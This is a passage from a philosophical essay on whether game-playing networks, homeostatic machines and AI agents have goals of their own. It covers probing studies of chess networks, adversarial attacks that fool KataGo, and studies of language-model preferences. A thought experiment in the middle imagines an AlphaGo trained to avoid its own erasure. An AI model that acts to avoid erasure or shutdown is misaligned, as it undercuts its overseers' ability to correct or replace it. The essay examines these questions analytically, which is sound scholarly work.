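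Butlin's verdict on Deep Blue is harder to accept. He says that a system that only plans, using a model its programmers supplied, is not an agent, because it hasn't learned and has little autonomy. Deep Blue fits that description fairly well, since it never learned from the results of its own moves. On this view, the machine that explicitly compared where billions of lines of play would lead has no goal, while a network that picks a move without searching ahead may have one. The opponent in Dennett's example would find the goal of winning equally useful for predicting both.

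Butlin's reliance on history has another awkward result. Philosophers sometimes imagine a perfect replica of an adult human that forms by chance in a swamp. The replica has never learned anything, so on Butlin's account it isn't an agent at first, and he accepts this. A swamp replica of Kasparov could then beat one grandmaster after another without having the goal of winning. It seems more natural to say that it has the goal despite its strange history.

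### The thermostat objection

Dennett accepts that a thermostat has a goal, and calls it the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. Many people find this absurd and so reject any view that implies it, but Dennett means only that the stance works, and for a thermostat it gains us almost nothing. By the method of Orseau and colleagues, the two explanations of a thermostat would score about equally, whereas we learn a great deal about a chess program from its goal of winning that we couldn't easily learn from its code.

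The other two accounts exclude the thermostat. Kenton and colleagues imagine that someone alters the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder, so they don't count the thermostat as an agent. They add that its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat and its design process together do count as an agent. Butlin excludes the thermostat because it never learned. He also excludes systems that learn which action brings the most reward if their actions don't affect the situation they face next.

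A thermostat that learned by trial and error could pass both tests. It might learn to switch on the heating at five in the morning because its reward depended on the room being warm at seven, even though heating at five earned nothing by itself. If the owner installed a faster heater, the thermostat would gradually learn to start later. By either account it would have a goal, at least while it kept learning. Neither account claims that the thermostat would feel or care about the goal, though people who find this conclusion absurd are probably thinking of goals in that way.

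The requirement of learning still needs a defence. Butlin took it from the philosopher Fred Dretske, and Dennett had asked Dretske why evolution or design couldn't do the same job as learning. Butlin admits that there is more to say on this. He also leaves testing his account on animals to later work, which is important because animals inherit much of their behaviour. If a spider inherits its whole method of building a web, a strict learning requirement implies that it doesn't build one in order to catch flies.

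### Whether such goals exist only for an observer

Dennett wrote in 1971 that whether something counts as an intentional system depends on how somebody is trying to predict its behaviour. Critics can object that if AlphaGo's goal depends on how we choose to look at it, the goal seems to be derived, like the meaning of a printed word. A being who could trace every electron in the hardware would predict every move without mentioning goals.

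The observer chooses the stance, but whether it works depends on how the machine behaves. Nobody could have predicted Deep Blue's games by assuming that it wanted to lose. The being who traced every electron could predict a hundred wins against a hundred opponents, but it would miss the pattern, because it would have no reason to expect the next win until it had done the whole calculation again. Someone who knew that the machine was playing to win would expect that win before the game began. Dennett later argued that the intentional stance picks out real patterns in behaviour, which anyone can find, even if a being with unlimited computing power could predict the behaviour without them.

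Searle could grant that the patterns are real and still deny that the machine has a goal, because predicting its behaviour well by assuming a goal doesn't show that it has one. Dennett would ask what more having a goal could involve. They already agree about how well the machine plays, so further facts about its play couldn't settle their disagreement, which is about what the word "goal" means.

The accounts of Kenton and colleagues and of Butlin depend less on the observer. People still have to decide which parts of a situation to include in the model and what to count as one system, but they can then reverse the heater and see whether the thermostat changes what it does. Someone who had never heard of Go and saw only numbers in DeepMind's training records could still discover that certain outputs had become more common because they tended to lead to +1.

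## What game-playing networks have learned about their games

A network that keeps winning must be choosing good moves, but its results don't show how it chooses them. It may have something like a grasp of the game, meaning that it keeps track of facts not visible on the board, such as what the opponent is threatening, and uses them to pick a move. Or it may only react to an enormous number of patterns of pieces, in ways that happen to win. To find out, researchers have examined the insides of chess networks and looked for positions that a strong Go program gets badly wrong.

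### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

A chessboard shows where the pieces stand, but a player has to work out whether a king is safe or a checkmate is coming. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, tested whether AlphaZero's network works out such things too. As a position passes through the network, each of 20 layers turns it into 16,384 numbers, called activations. The team trained "probes" to estimate a human chess concept from the activations of a single layer. A probe multiplies each activation a by a weight w and adds up the results:

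estimate = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

Such a simple sum can't work out much chess for itself, so if it gives good estimates, the network must have done most of the work. The team typically trained a probe on 100,000 positions from human games, tested it on 30,000 others and scored it as

r² = 1 − (squared error of the probe / squared error of always guessing the average)

If guessing the average gave an error of 4 and the probe's error was 1, for example, r² would be 0.75.

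One of the concepts was the overall score that Stockfish, the chess program AlphaZero had beaten, gives a position before searching. Early in training, the probes could hardly estimate this score. After 64,000 of the network's million training steps, they reached an r² above 0.75 from the tenth layer on. Other probes detected with high accuracy whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move. AlphaZero had never seen a human game, so it must have learned to compute this information by playing against itself.

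The team looked at the positions where the probe's estimate differed most from Stockfish's score. In all twelve where the probe was too favourable to White, White could take Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange of queens. These errors apparently reflected a real difference between the two programs. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore such a capture because its search plays out the exchange first. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through the exchange, so its network has to take the capture into account.

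The probes failed on some concepts, many of them about pawns. The network may not use these concepts, or it may store them in a form that a simple sum can't recover.

A probe can detect a threat from what AlphaZero's network computes between receiving a position and giving its reply. Block's table of answers has no such intermediate step, so the network isn't a bare table. This is a modest conclusion, though, because Deep Blue also contained a number for king safety, and Davis still thought it knew hardly anything about chess.

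McGrath and colleagues also warn that a probe shows only a correlation. A layer could contain information about threats that has no effect on the move, or the probe could be detecting something else that usually accompanies a threat. To find out whether a network uses a piece of information, researchers have to alter that information inside the network and see whether the move changes.

### Signs that a network looks ahead

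In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a program similar to AlphaZero, with its tree search switched off. In one of their puzzles, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The network finds the sacrifice. It could have learned that sacrifices often work in similar-looking positions, or it could somehow have taken the rook's later move into account.

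The team started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 or so that Leela's network solved and a weaker network did not, since a simple rule of thumb was less likely to solve these. They then altered each puzzle's position slightly, for instance by adding or removing a piece, in a way that greatly changed the network's preferred move. Leela's network keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. The team ran it on the original puzzle but replaced the activations for one square with those from the altered position. If the network needed the information stored for that square, it would give the right move a lower probability.

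The square where the player's *next* piece would land, h4 in the example, mattered a great deal. The team measured the effect in log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the right move. In the tenth layer, replacing the activations for this square reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. The team also tested the most important of the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the squares where they had changed the position and where the first move landed. Replacing the activations for that square reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would cut 50% to about 37%. The network's choice of a first move therefore depended on information about a move it couldn't make until the opponent had replied.

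Jenner and colleagues also found parts of the network that pass information between squares the way the pieces move. Twenty-two mostly linked squares a knight's move apart, and others did the same for bishops and rooks. In the longer puzzles, the team stopped the parts for the piece due to move next from passing on information from the square where it would land. In 60% of these puzzles, this cut the log odds of the right move by at least 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Blocking the parts for other kinds of piece had little effect. Lyre had said that a knight gets its meaning from its role in the game, and this mechanism responds to part of that role and helps to choose the move.

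A probe could read the player's next move from the network's activations with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a network with random weights, so its accuracy depended on what the trained network had learned.

These results come from difficult puzzles that the network had solved, so they don't show how often it looks ahead in an ordinary game. The experiments also followed a single line of play and did not test whether the network compares several lines, as a tree search does. A follow-up paper, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025), reports that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line, but that this behavior depends heavily on the position.

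Searle could accept these findings without changing his mind, since the man in his chess room could do the same calculations. The experiments count more against the view that a network merely reacts to how the board looks, because in at least some positions its reaction depends on how the game is likely to continue.

### Solutions that the network finds and drops

The same network often finds the right move in an earlier layer but plays a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found this by checking which move the network would choose if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer preferred the solution but the final output was another move, compared with 23,601 puzzles, selected by otherwise similar criteria, that the network solved.

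When Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner's tests on the dropped solutions, they found the same signs of look-ahead, although some of the effects were smaller. In 63.4% of the puzzles, the right move was still ahead until the last step of the final layer. These results suggest that the earlier layers hadn't just guessed luckily, even though they play much worse than the whole network. In a tournament, the whole network was rated 2,268, while versions that stopped around the middle were rated about 1,000.

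Most of the solutions the network dropped were sacrifices, and it usually played a quiet move instead. The researchers suspected that its later layers had learned a general preference for safe play, which is sensible in most positions but wrong in these. To test this, they adjusted the network's activations to weaken the preference, and it then solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong. The network also forecasts the result of the game, and in 97.0% of the puzzles its forecast was better for the position after the right move than for the one after the move it chose.

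The network passed up a forced checkmate two moves away in more than a fifth of these puzzles, which is hard to explain if it understands chess. But it also represents a winning line that it isn't going to play, and the view that it only reacts has to account for that. A cautious person may also distrust a sacrifice, but she plays it once she has worked out that it leads to checkmate. The network has no step that gives a calculated win priority over a general habit.

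In normal use, Leela's tree search performs something like this step. Sandmann and colleagues report that in these positions the network's training target, which comes from such searches, would give almost all its weight to the solution. The mistakes are therefore better evidence about the network than about the complete program. The same caution applies to AlphaGo.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

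Probes for human concepts can find only concepts people already know. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut and colleagues looked for chess concepts in AlphaZero that people don't have. They picked out complex positions by comparing versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training, then searched the network's activations for patterns that might represent a concept. They kept a pattern only if they could teach it to another AI program and it was typical of AlphaZero's games but not of human ones.

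The team then showed examples of these concepts to four of the world's top grandmasters, along with part of AlphaZero's search as an explanation. All four did better on positions that required the concepts after studying the examples.

If AlphaZero's skill consisted of unrelated reactions to particular positions, memorising some of them wouldn't have helped a grandmaster with other positions. The improvement suggests that at least part of what AlphaZero learned has a general form that a person can pick up from examples. However, the study had only four players, and some of their improvement may have come simply from practising on unusual positions. Schut and colleagues also looked only for concepts that correspond to a simple pattern in the activations, while a plan may combine several. People can also learn something general from a source that understands nothing, as they did about the tides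 from tables of high water, so learning from a player doesn't show that the player understands what it teaches.

### A ring of stones that KataGo misjudges

The best evidence against a human-like grasp of Go comes from KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. In 2023, Wang and colleagues trained a program to beat it. Their program's strategy relied more on a particular mistake by KataGo than on playing Go well, and human amateurs could copy it.

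The plan uses the basic rule that a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker lets KataGo's stones form a ring around some of the attacker's stones, then gradually surrounds the ring from outside. A human player can see that the ring is in danger, but KataGo keeps playing elsewhere until it can no longer save the stones. Losing such a large group usually means losing the game.

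KataGo's developer tried to fix the weakness by adding positions from such attacks to the program's training. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested how well this had worked by training new attackers. One won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version, which used 4,096 simulations per move in its tree search. In February 2024 the developer added positions from that attacker as well. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker, which won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version even when KataGo used 65,536 simulations per move.

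The extra training helped, since Wang's attacker had won a larger share of its games against a version without that training. The new attackers also had to use rings of different shapes. But Tseng and colleagues say that the differences in shape hardly affect the best way to play and that a person can easily handle all the positions. So KataGo had learned to handle the rings it trained on better than rings in general. The latest version tested dates from May 2024, so these experiments can't show whether later versions still have the weakness.

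A person who knows the rule of capture can apply it to a group of any shape by counting the empty points around it. If KataGo had the same concept of a group in danger, the ring would make no difference. KataGo seems to have learned something that agrees with the human concept in nearly all the positions that come up in ordinary games but differs from it in a few others. McGrath and colleagues raised this possibility about their probes, which can't distinguish a concept from something that usually accompanies it. A probe trained only on ordinary games might well find "group in danger" inside KataGo, and the attacker would show that what the probe had found was not quite the human concept.

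Searching further doesn't reliably correct the mistake, because if the network rates the ring as very likely safe, the search tends to spend little time on moves that would rescue it.

A defender of KataGo can point out that people make systematic mistakes too. Most people see two equal lines as unequal when the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions, and nobody concludes that they have no concept of length. But people can measure the lines and allow for the illusion next time, even though the lines still look unequal. Someone who had lost one ring of stones could likewise be told why and would watch out for rings of every shape. KataGo has no way to check its impression of a group against the rule, although the rule is written into its code. Still, just as an illusion doesn't show that people can't see, a failure in rare positions doesn't show that KataGo has no grasp of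 Go in the positions where it plays superbly.

### Shin Jin-seo's match against KataGo

In September 2026, PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* reported what looked like a more straightforward human victory. The grandmaster was Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, and the engine was KataGo. They had played in Seoul in July, in a series of three games to mark the tenth anniversary of AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol. International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* gives these results:

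| Date | Winner | Result | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July | KataGo | Shin resigned | 245 |
| 19 July | Shin | By 4.5 points | 290 |
| 21 July | Shin | By 11.5 points | 221 |

The headline leaves out that Shin had a head start, whereas Lee had faced AlphaGo on even terms. Shin began with two black handicap stones on the board, worth about 18.5 points, and KataGo-style analysis gave him a 99% chance of winning before the first move.

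The time limits also favoured Shin. According to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *인간 승리···신진서, AI 카타고에 두 점 접바둑 1패 후 2승 ‘역전 우승’*, he had five hours for each game and then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. KataGo ran on four consumer graphics cards. Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) adds that KataGo could not calculate while Shin was thinking.

The series therefore doesn't show that people have caught up with Go programs. Shin said beforehand that it was impossible to beat one in an even game. *Humans strike back* (The Korea Times, 2026) quotes him as saying afterwards that he still couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with a two-stone head start. In the first game, KataGo made up the whole deficit after he made a mistake in one corner. A win with a head start measures the gap in strength between two players, but gives little evidence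 of whether the stronger one understands the game.

Shin did not use the ring trick either, as far as the accounts of his games show. He mostly tried to keep the position simple and hold on to his lead. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that in the second game he followed an opening sequence of more than 50 moves without a mistake, which settled a quarter of the board. Go programs had introduced sequences of this kind over the previous ten years. The commentator Park Jung-sang thought that if people had not trained with AI during those years, even three stones would hardly have been enough. This training is a much larger, though less controlled, example of what Schut and colleagues tried with their four grandmasters. It is also weaker evidence of shared concepts, because a player can memorise 50 moves without knowing why they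 are good.

Shin told The Korea Times that the program's weakness seemed to be that it was too perfect: "Even when it is behind, it doesn't take desperate risks." A person who is losing may set a trap that fails against the right reply, hoping the opponent won't find it. Suppose that ordinary moves now win only 1% of the time, and that a human opponent would miss the right reply to the trap 40% of the time. The trap is then by far the better choice. But KataGo learned from games against itself, and its search assumes that the opponent replies as well as KataGo would, so it rates the trap as likely to fail. This probably explains what Shin noticed. KataGo has learned a great deal about Go positions but almost nothing about the people who play them, and human players use both kinds of knowledge.

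KataGo may not care whether it loses, but the fact that it doesn't take desperate risks is no evidence of this, just as Leela's preference for safe moves is no evidence that it is afraid. If KataGo's developer trained it against opponents who often fall into traps, it would learn to set traps when it was behind, and nobody would think that it had started to mind losing.

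## What self-maintenance adds when it is built into machines

KataGo risks nothing when it plays, and enactivists think a machine with nothing at risk lacks something essential. If they are right, building self-maintenance into a machine should make an identifiable difference. Researchers have been trying to build such machines since the 1940s, and the results help answer three questions: whether self-maintenance is enough for intelligence, whether intelligence requires it, and whether a machine can have it at all.

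### Ashby's homeostat

In 1948 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built a machine called the homeostat. It had four connected units, each with a needle that moved in response to electric currents from the others. Each needle's position determined the current its unit sent out, so a disturbance in one unit spread to all four. If a needle swung too far from the centre, a switch in its unit jumped to another of 25 settings, which changed how the unit responded to the others. The switches kept jumping until all four needles settled near the centre. If Ashby then reversed a connection, so that a current that had steadied a needle now pushed it further out, the switches would start jumping again until the machine was stable.

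The homeostat adapted to faults that Ashby had not prepared it for, but it did so by trial and error. Its four switches had 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations of settings, and nothing in the machine favoured the promising ones. Random search works if many combinations are stable. If only one were stable, the machine would need 390,625 tries on average, or almost two weeks at one every three seconds. If it could instead find the right setting for each switch separately and keep it, it would need about 100 tries, or five minutes. The homeostat also kept no record of wirings that had worked, so if an old fault came back, it had to search again.

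Van Gelder thought that chess intelligence lies in knowing what to ignore, so the homeostat, which ignored nothing, is a poor example of intelligence, however reliably it returned to its bounds. A bacterium is a better test of whether self-maintenance is enough because, unlike the homeostat, it keeps itself alive. But it steers by recent changes in the sugar around it, so it would reach more sugar only by luck if the only route led through an area with less. Deep Blue could give up a piece to win one later. Even Jaeger agrees that a single cell has no cognitive capabilities. Self-maintenance is therefore not enough for intelligence, at least if intelligence includes planning.

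### A robot with its eyes swapped

Di Paolo (2000), in *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions*, applied Ashby's idea to a simulated robot that moved towards lights and was controlled by a small network of artificial neurons. Whenever a neuron's activity went out of bounds, the connections around that neuron changed until its activity was back in range. Di Paolo used simulated evolution, which keeps the better robots in each generation and varies them, to produce robots that approached one light after another and kept their neurons within bounds.

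He then swapped left and right in the robots' vision. People can adapt to goggles that do this, though it takes them a long time. At first the robots could no longer find the lights. In most cases the swap also pushed neurons out of bounds, so their connections began to change. After failing for a long time, the robots began approaching the lights again. They also recovered from drastic changes in the strength of their sensors and motors.

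The rule for changing connections did not mention light. Following it probably restored light-seeking because evolution had selected robots both for finding lights and for keeping their neurons in range. In the robots that survived, the neurons tended to be in range when the robot was approaching a light, so a robot that had stopped approaching lights kept rewiring itself until it started again. A robot whose neurons also stayed in range in the dark would not have rewired itself. The connection between stable neurons and finding lights therefore came from Di Paolo's selection, and the robot did not need light to keep its neurons working.

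Di Paolo's robot is still impressive in one respect, because it changed its behaviour when its actions had different effects, which is the ability Kenton and colleagues ask about. AlphaGo's finished networks could not do this, but a program that keeps learning from reward can also adapt to swapped sensors. To show that self-regulation made the difference, we would have to compare Di Paolo's robot with one that changed its connections whenever it received less light. If both recovered equally well, the benefit would come from continued learning, whatever triggers it.

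### Reward as a return to a set point

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, combined self-regulation with learning from reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer decides what earns a reward. In their theory, the reward depends on the condition of the agent's body. They describe the body by a list of quantities h, such as temperature and blood sugar, each with an ideal value h*, its set point. The agent's "drive" D measures how far the body is from all its set points:

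D = ( Σ |h* − h|ⁿ )^(1/m)

Here n and m are constants that determine how steeply the drive rises. The reward for anything that happens is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

reward = D before − D after

Suppose that n is 4 and m is 2, and that a meal supplies one unit of energy. If an agent is four units short of energy, the meal reduces its drive from 16 to 9, a reward of 7. If it is only two units short, the reward is 3. If it is already at its set point, the reward is −1, because the meal takes it past the ideal. The reward also depends on other needs, so an agent four units short of both energy and water gets only about 4.3 from the same meal. AlphaGo, by contrast, got +1 for a win however many games it had already won.

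Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent that maximises these rewards also keeps its body as close to the set points as it can, provided that it counts later rewards for less than earlier ones. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, a number below 1, the rewards add up to

D₀ − (1 − γ) × (D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

where D₀ is the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on are the drives after each step. The agent can't change D₀, so the only way to increase the total is to reduce the later drives. If γ were 1, the total would depend only on where the agent started and finished. An agent that went from a drive of 16 straight to 0 would then collect 16, and so would one that went up to 36 first, although the detour might have killed a real animal. With γ at 0.9, the direct route still earns 16, but the detour earns only 12.4.

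The theory also explains how an animal can act before anything has gone wrong. Alcohol lowers body temperature. In one experiment, animals received a signal before each daily injection of alcohol, and over eight days the drop in temperature disappeared. On the ninth day they got the signal without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal, which suggests that they had learned to warm up in advance. Keramati and Gutkin simulated agents that could respond to such a signal by warming up or doing nothing. The agents learned to warm up, and their temperature also rose above normal when the alcohol didn't come.

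This self-regulation is much more capable than Ashby's, and later work has extended it. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, review simulations in which agents learned to move their whole bodies only because they had to reach food. They also point out that a good regulator may let one quantity get worse for a while to correct another, as a body runs a fever to fight an infection. But the foresight in these examples comes from the learning algorithm, and the drive only determines what the agent learns to bring about.

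The designer still chooses the set points, as Rafiee and Sutton observe of control systems in general, but this is a weak objection by itself because animals did not choose theirs either. A more serious difficulty is that the formula works for any target. Suppose h is the number of games AlphaGo has won and h* is a million. With n and m both equal to 1, every win reduces the drive by 1 and so earns a reward of +1. Winning would then count as a return towards a set point, although AlphaGo's body would be no better off. An animal needs to stay warm because it dies if it gets too cold, and the formula leaves out that consequence.

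### An AlphaGo that pays for its electricity

To see what a real need would add, suppose AlphaGo has to pay for its own electricity. Each game takes 2 units from its bank account, and each win adds prize money. If the account is empty after a game, the operators erase AlphaGo and every copy of it.

If AlphaGo earned money by winning and was erased when the money ran out, but nothing else about it changed, it would play exactly as before, because it would have no information about how much money it had left. It would meet part of the enactivists' condition on norms, because a version trained to lose would soon run out of money and be erased. But it would still lack what Di Paolo calls adaptivity, since it would play the same way even when one more loss would erase it.

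Suppose the operators let AlphaGo see its balance, choose its opponents and decide how long to think, and train it to stay in business. A strong opponent offers a prize of 10, and AlphaGo has a 50% chance of beating him. A weak one offers a prize of 4, and AlphaGo has a 95% chance. After paying for electricity, it can expect to gain 3 units from the first game and 1.8 from the second. With 20 units in the bank, it should play the strong opponent. With only 2 units left, it should play the weak one, because that lowers its chance of being erased from 50% to 5%. Its choice now depends on its own condition, as adaptivity requires.

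However, it might play worse Go. Suppose thinking for twice as long would cost another 2 units and raise its chance of beating the strong opponent from 50% to 55%. The extra half unit of expected prize money would not cover the cost, so a program that had to survive would save the electricity, while one designed only to win would take the extra time. Bigger prizes would make it worth thinking longer, but any operator could have set the original AlphaGo to think longer too.

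This second AlphaGo also meets the activity condition more clearly, since it changes its own circumstances by choosing which games to play. It does not mark itself off from its surroundings, because the operators decide which files and machines belong to it. The operators also invented the threat it faces, but that alone can't disqualify it, since a person may lose her home under rules that other people made. However, a person uses food to rebuild her body, while AlphaGo's electricity keeps its processors running without replacing any of their parts.

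Whether the program has become more intelligent is a separate question. It has gained a skill by learning to manage money, but that skill did not come from the threat of erasure. An identical program could have the same training and see the same balance, while its operators had secretly decided never to erase it. The two programs would carry out the same calculations and make the same choices for as long as both were running. Even Block, who thinks that intelligence depends on what goes on inside a system, could find no difference between them. So if one is intelligent, the other is too, even though only one is at risk of erasure.

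An enactivist could answer that the two programs are different systems because only one is precarious. That is a fair description, and it may bear on whether survival is that program's own goal. But being precarious doesn't make the program better at Go or anything else. Erasing programs that fail and copying those that succeed could improve play over many generations, but the improvement would come from selection among the copies. AlphaGo had already improved in a similar way through self-play, by learning from wins and losses without any threat of erasure.

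### Whether intelligence needs self-maintenance

A person who no longer cares whether she lives can still reason well. She might finish a difficult proof while refusing treatment for a fatal illness. This shows that intelligence doesn't require a wish to survive, but an enactivist can reply that her body still maintains itself, whatever she wants. Medicine can take over part of this work. A dialysis machine can clean her blood and a ventilator can breathe for her without making her worse at mathematics. But her cells still repair themselves, so no human case can remove self-maintenance altogether.

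AlphaGo plays superb Go without maintaining itself, so great skill at one task does not require self-maintenance. The language models that have made progress on ARC-AGI-3 are stronger evidence that machines can do without it, because they have to work out unfamiliar games and do not maintain themselves either. Jaeger lists seven requirements for general intelligence and says that only three of them (reasoning, problem solving and learning) can be properly formalised. He predicts that if anyone ever creates such intelligence artificially, it will come out of a biological laboratory. If a system that doesn't maintain itself came to satisfy every requirement except setting its own goals, self-maintenance would remain necessary for general intelligence only by his definition.

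It is also uncertain whether norms require bodily self-maintenance. Di Paolo (2010), in *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*, asks whether a habit can have an identity beyond that of the organism. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, go further and treat error as a lack of coordination between an agent's goals and its patterns of perceiving and acting. They discuss a well-known mistake in which a baby who has repeatedly found a toy in place A reaches for A again after watching someone hide it in place B. This does not threaten the baby's life, but on their account it is a mistake because her habit of reaching for A clashes with her goal of getting the toy.

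Something similar seems to happen in the chess network that finds a winning sacrifice in an earlier layer but then plays a safe move. The parallel is incomplete, because the network's preference for safe moves does not change during play, while a baby's habit grows stronger or weaker with use. But if Barandiaran and Rama are right, a machine that kept learning might have standards of its own without a metabolism. It would need habits that depended on one another and could interfere with one another.

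### Keeping a number in range or keeping a body in repair

In 2019 the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed making robots vulnerable on purpose. Robots are usually built to be tough so that they don't have to monitor their own condition. Man and Damasio suggested building them from soft materials with many sensors inside, so that a robot could detect a cut or a strain and act to keep its body within safe limits. They thought such a machine might have something like feelings, and that what it did could then matter to it. They were proposing a line of research and had not built such a robot.

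Jaeger's argument would exclude their robot, because people would have supplied its sensors and motors. He says that to escape this limit, an algorithm would have to generate its own hardware according to its own goals, and that engineers do not yet have materials flexible enough. Current work on robots that recover from damage has a more modest aim. *Fault Recovery Through Online Adaptation of Boolean Network Robots* (Baldini, Braccini and Roli, 2025), for example, studies robots that adjust their controllers after a fault to regain the desired behaviour. A robot that learns to walk on a broken leg has not repaired the leg.

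Jaeger accepts that computers can imitate self-production. Researchers have long had programs in which patterns on a grid produce more patterns, and others whose operations rewrite the program's own rules. He thinks that such a simulation would still not be alive. Searle made a similar point in 1980 when he said that nobody expects a computer simulation of a fire to burn down the neighbourhood. But some simulations do produce the real thing, as when a computer simulates a person adding two numbers and gets the actual sum. So we need to know whether a simulation of self-maintenance actually maintains itself, as a simulation of adding actually adds.

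We can test this by switching off the regulation and seeing what happens to the parts that did the regulating. If Ashby had disconnected the homeostat's switches, the needles might have stayed at the edge of their range, but the magnets and wires would have been undamaged, and he could have reconnected the switches a month later and carried on. The neurons in Di Paolo's robot are numbers in a computer, which runs equally well whether or not they are in range. But if someone blocks a bacterium's metabolism and keeps it warm, its membrane and enzymes break down, and after a while removing the block will not revive it. By this test, the homeostat and Di Paolo's robot only model self-maintenance. A soft robot could pass if cuts it failed to protect spread until its sensors and motors stopped working.

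Another possible test is to falsify the robot's battery reading. If the gauge shows a full battery while the battery is running down, the robot will not look for its charger. This suggests that it was only keeping a number in range, but it does not prove that the robot has no needs, because animals also rely on signals that can mislead them. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that an animal judges what food will do for its body partly by taste, and that very tasty food can therefore lead it to overeat.

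Jaeger could agree that the soft robot protects its body but still deny that it maintains itself, because it doesn't make its own parts. He disagrees with Man and Damasio about how many of a cell's functions a machine must perform before its condition can matter to it. They could still agree on every observation of the robot, since anyone can check whether a machine makes its parts. Tests of damage and repair can't settle the disagreement, because a sceptic can accept that a robot repairs every cut and still ask why the cuts should matter to the robot.

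An experiment could show whether vulnerability makes robots more intelligent. Engineers could give a soft robot and an armoured one the same program and see which learned new tasks faster. If the soft robot did better, the reason might simply be that its body gave it more information. To check, they could record the signals from its cuts and strains and feed convincing imitations of them to the armoured robot. If the armoured robot then learned just as fast, the soft robot's advantage would have come from the information, and the danger would have mattered only as a way of getting it.

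## Whether today's AI agents have goals of their own

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser, and given a task to carry out over many steps. Unlike Deep Blue, it can write about its task, its makers and the possibility of being switched off. The critics require a system to distinguish itself from its surroundings, keep itself going in them and make its own value judgements. Deep Blue and AlphaGo clearly fail all three conditions. Whether an AI agent meets them is less clear, partly because it isn't obvious what the agent is.

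### Weights, running copies and characters

An AI agent's self could be the model's weights, one running copy of the model or the character it presents. The weights are the billions of numbers that training produced. They do nothing until someone runs them, and a company can run thousands of copies at once. A running copy starts when someone gives the model a task and usually ends with the task. It differs from other copies mainly in its context, the text of the task so far, which the model processes before each step. The character is the personality the developer trained the model to present, usually a helpful assistant with a name. It may carry over when a company releases a new model under the old name, and the same weights can produce other characters on request.

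It matters whether we mean a running copy of a model or the weights that copies share. If one copy bargains for a buyer and another for a seller, the first seeks a low price and the second a high one, though the weights they share are not biased toward either.

A model's weights, running copies and character don't draw their own boundaries as a cell does. The developer decides what goes into the weights file. Software written by people labels each piece of a running copy's context as coming from the user, a tool or the model. The character has no sharp boundary, because the developer can adjust it and users can sometimes talk the model out of it.

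The running copy comes closest to being an individual, because it has a history. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, who hold that agency requires such a history, discuss laboratories in which an AI system forms hypotheses, has a robot test them and uses the results to form new ones. Such a laboratory can run for a long time without human help, but people prescribed what it does. An AI agent that carries notes from one task to the next builds up something like a personal history, although anyone who can edit the notes can change that history.

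### Who keeps an agent running

Self-maintenance is the easiest condition to check, and today's AI agents don't meet it. Companies pay for their electricity, technicians replace failed processors and factories make new ones. Agents also don't deteriorate when they stop working. A company could store an agent's weights and the text of a half-finished task for a year, then resume the task from the same word.

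An agent in charge of a data centre could take over some of this upkeep, for instance by ordering spare parts. It would then help maintain the machines it runs on, which AlphaGo never did. But if it did this only because someone had assigned it the job, it would maintain another company's data centre just as readily.

### Whether models have preferences

A model can't judge its own values unless it has some. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for them in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked each model which of two it would prefer. They put the options in both orders, because models often favour whichever comes first. They then tried to explain all of a model's choices by giving each outcome an average utility μ and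 a variance σ², so that

P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²) )

The function Φ turns the number in brackets into a probability. If the number is 0, the model picks x half the time, and if it is 1, about 84% of the time.

The formula fitted larger models better. Their choices also contained fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models' choices did so in less than 1%. The utilities also predicted some answers to open-ended questions. For example, when asked which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the one with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

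Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have already emerged in AI. Consistency alone is weak evidence for that. Deep Blue's evaluation function gave every position a number, so its rankings could not contain a cycle, and a program that always chose the alphabetically first option would also be consistent. The range of outcomes that the models ranked is more impressive, since nobody had written a rule for scoring topics as different as parrots and property rights.

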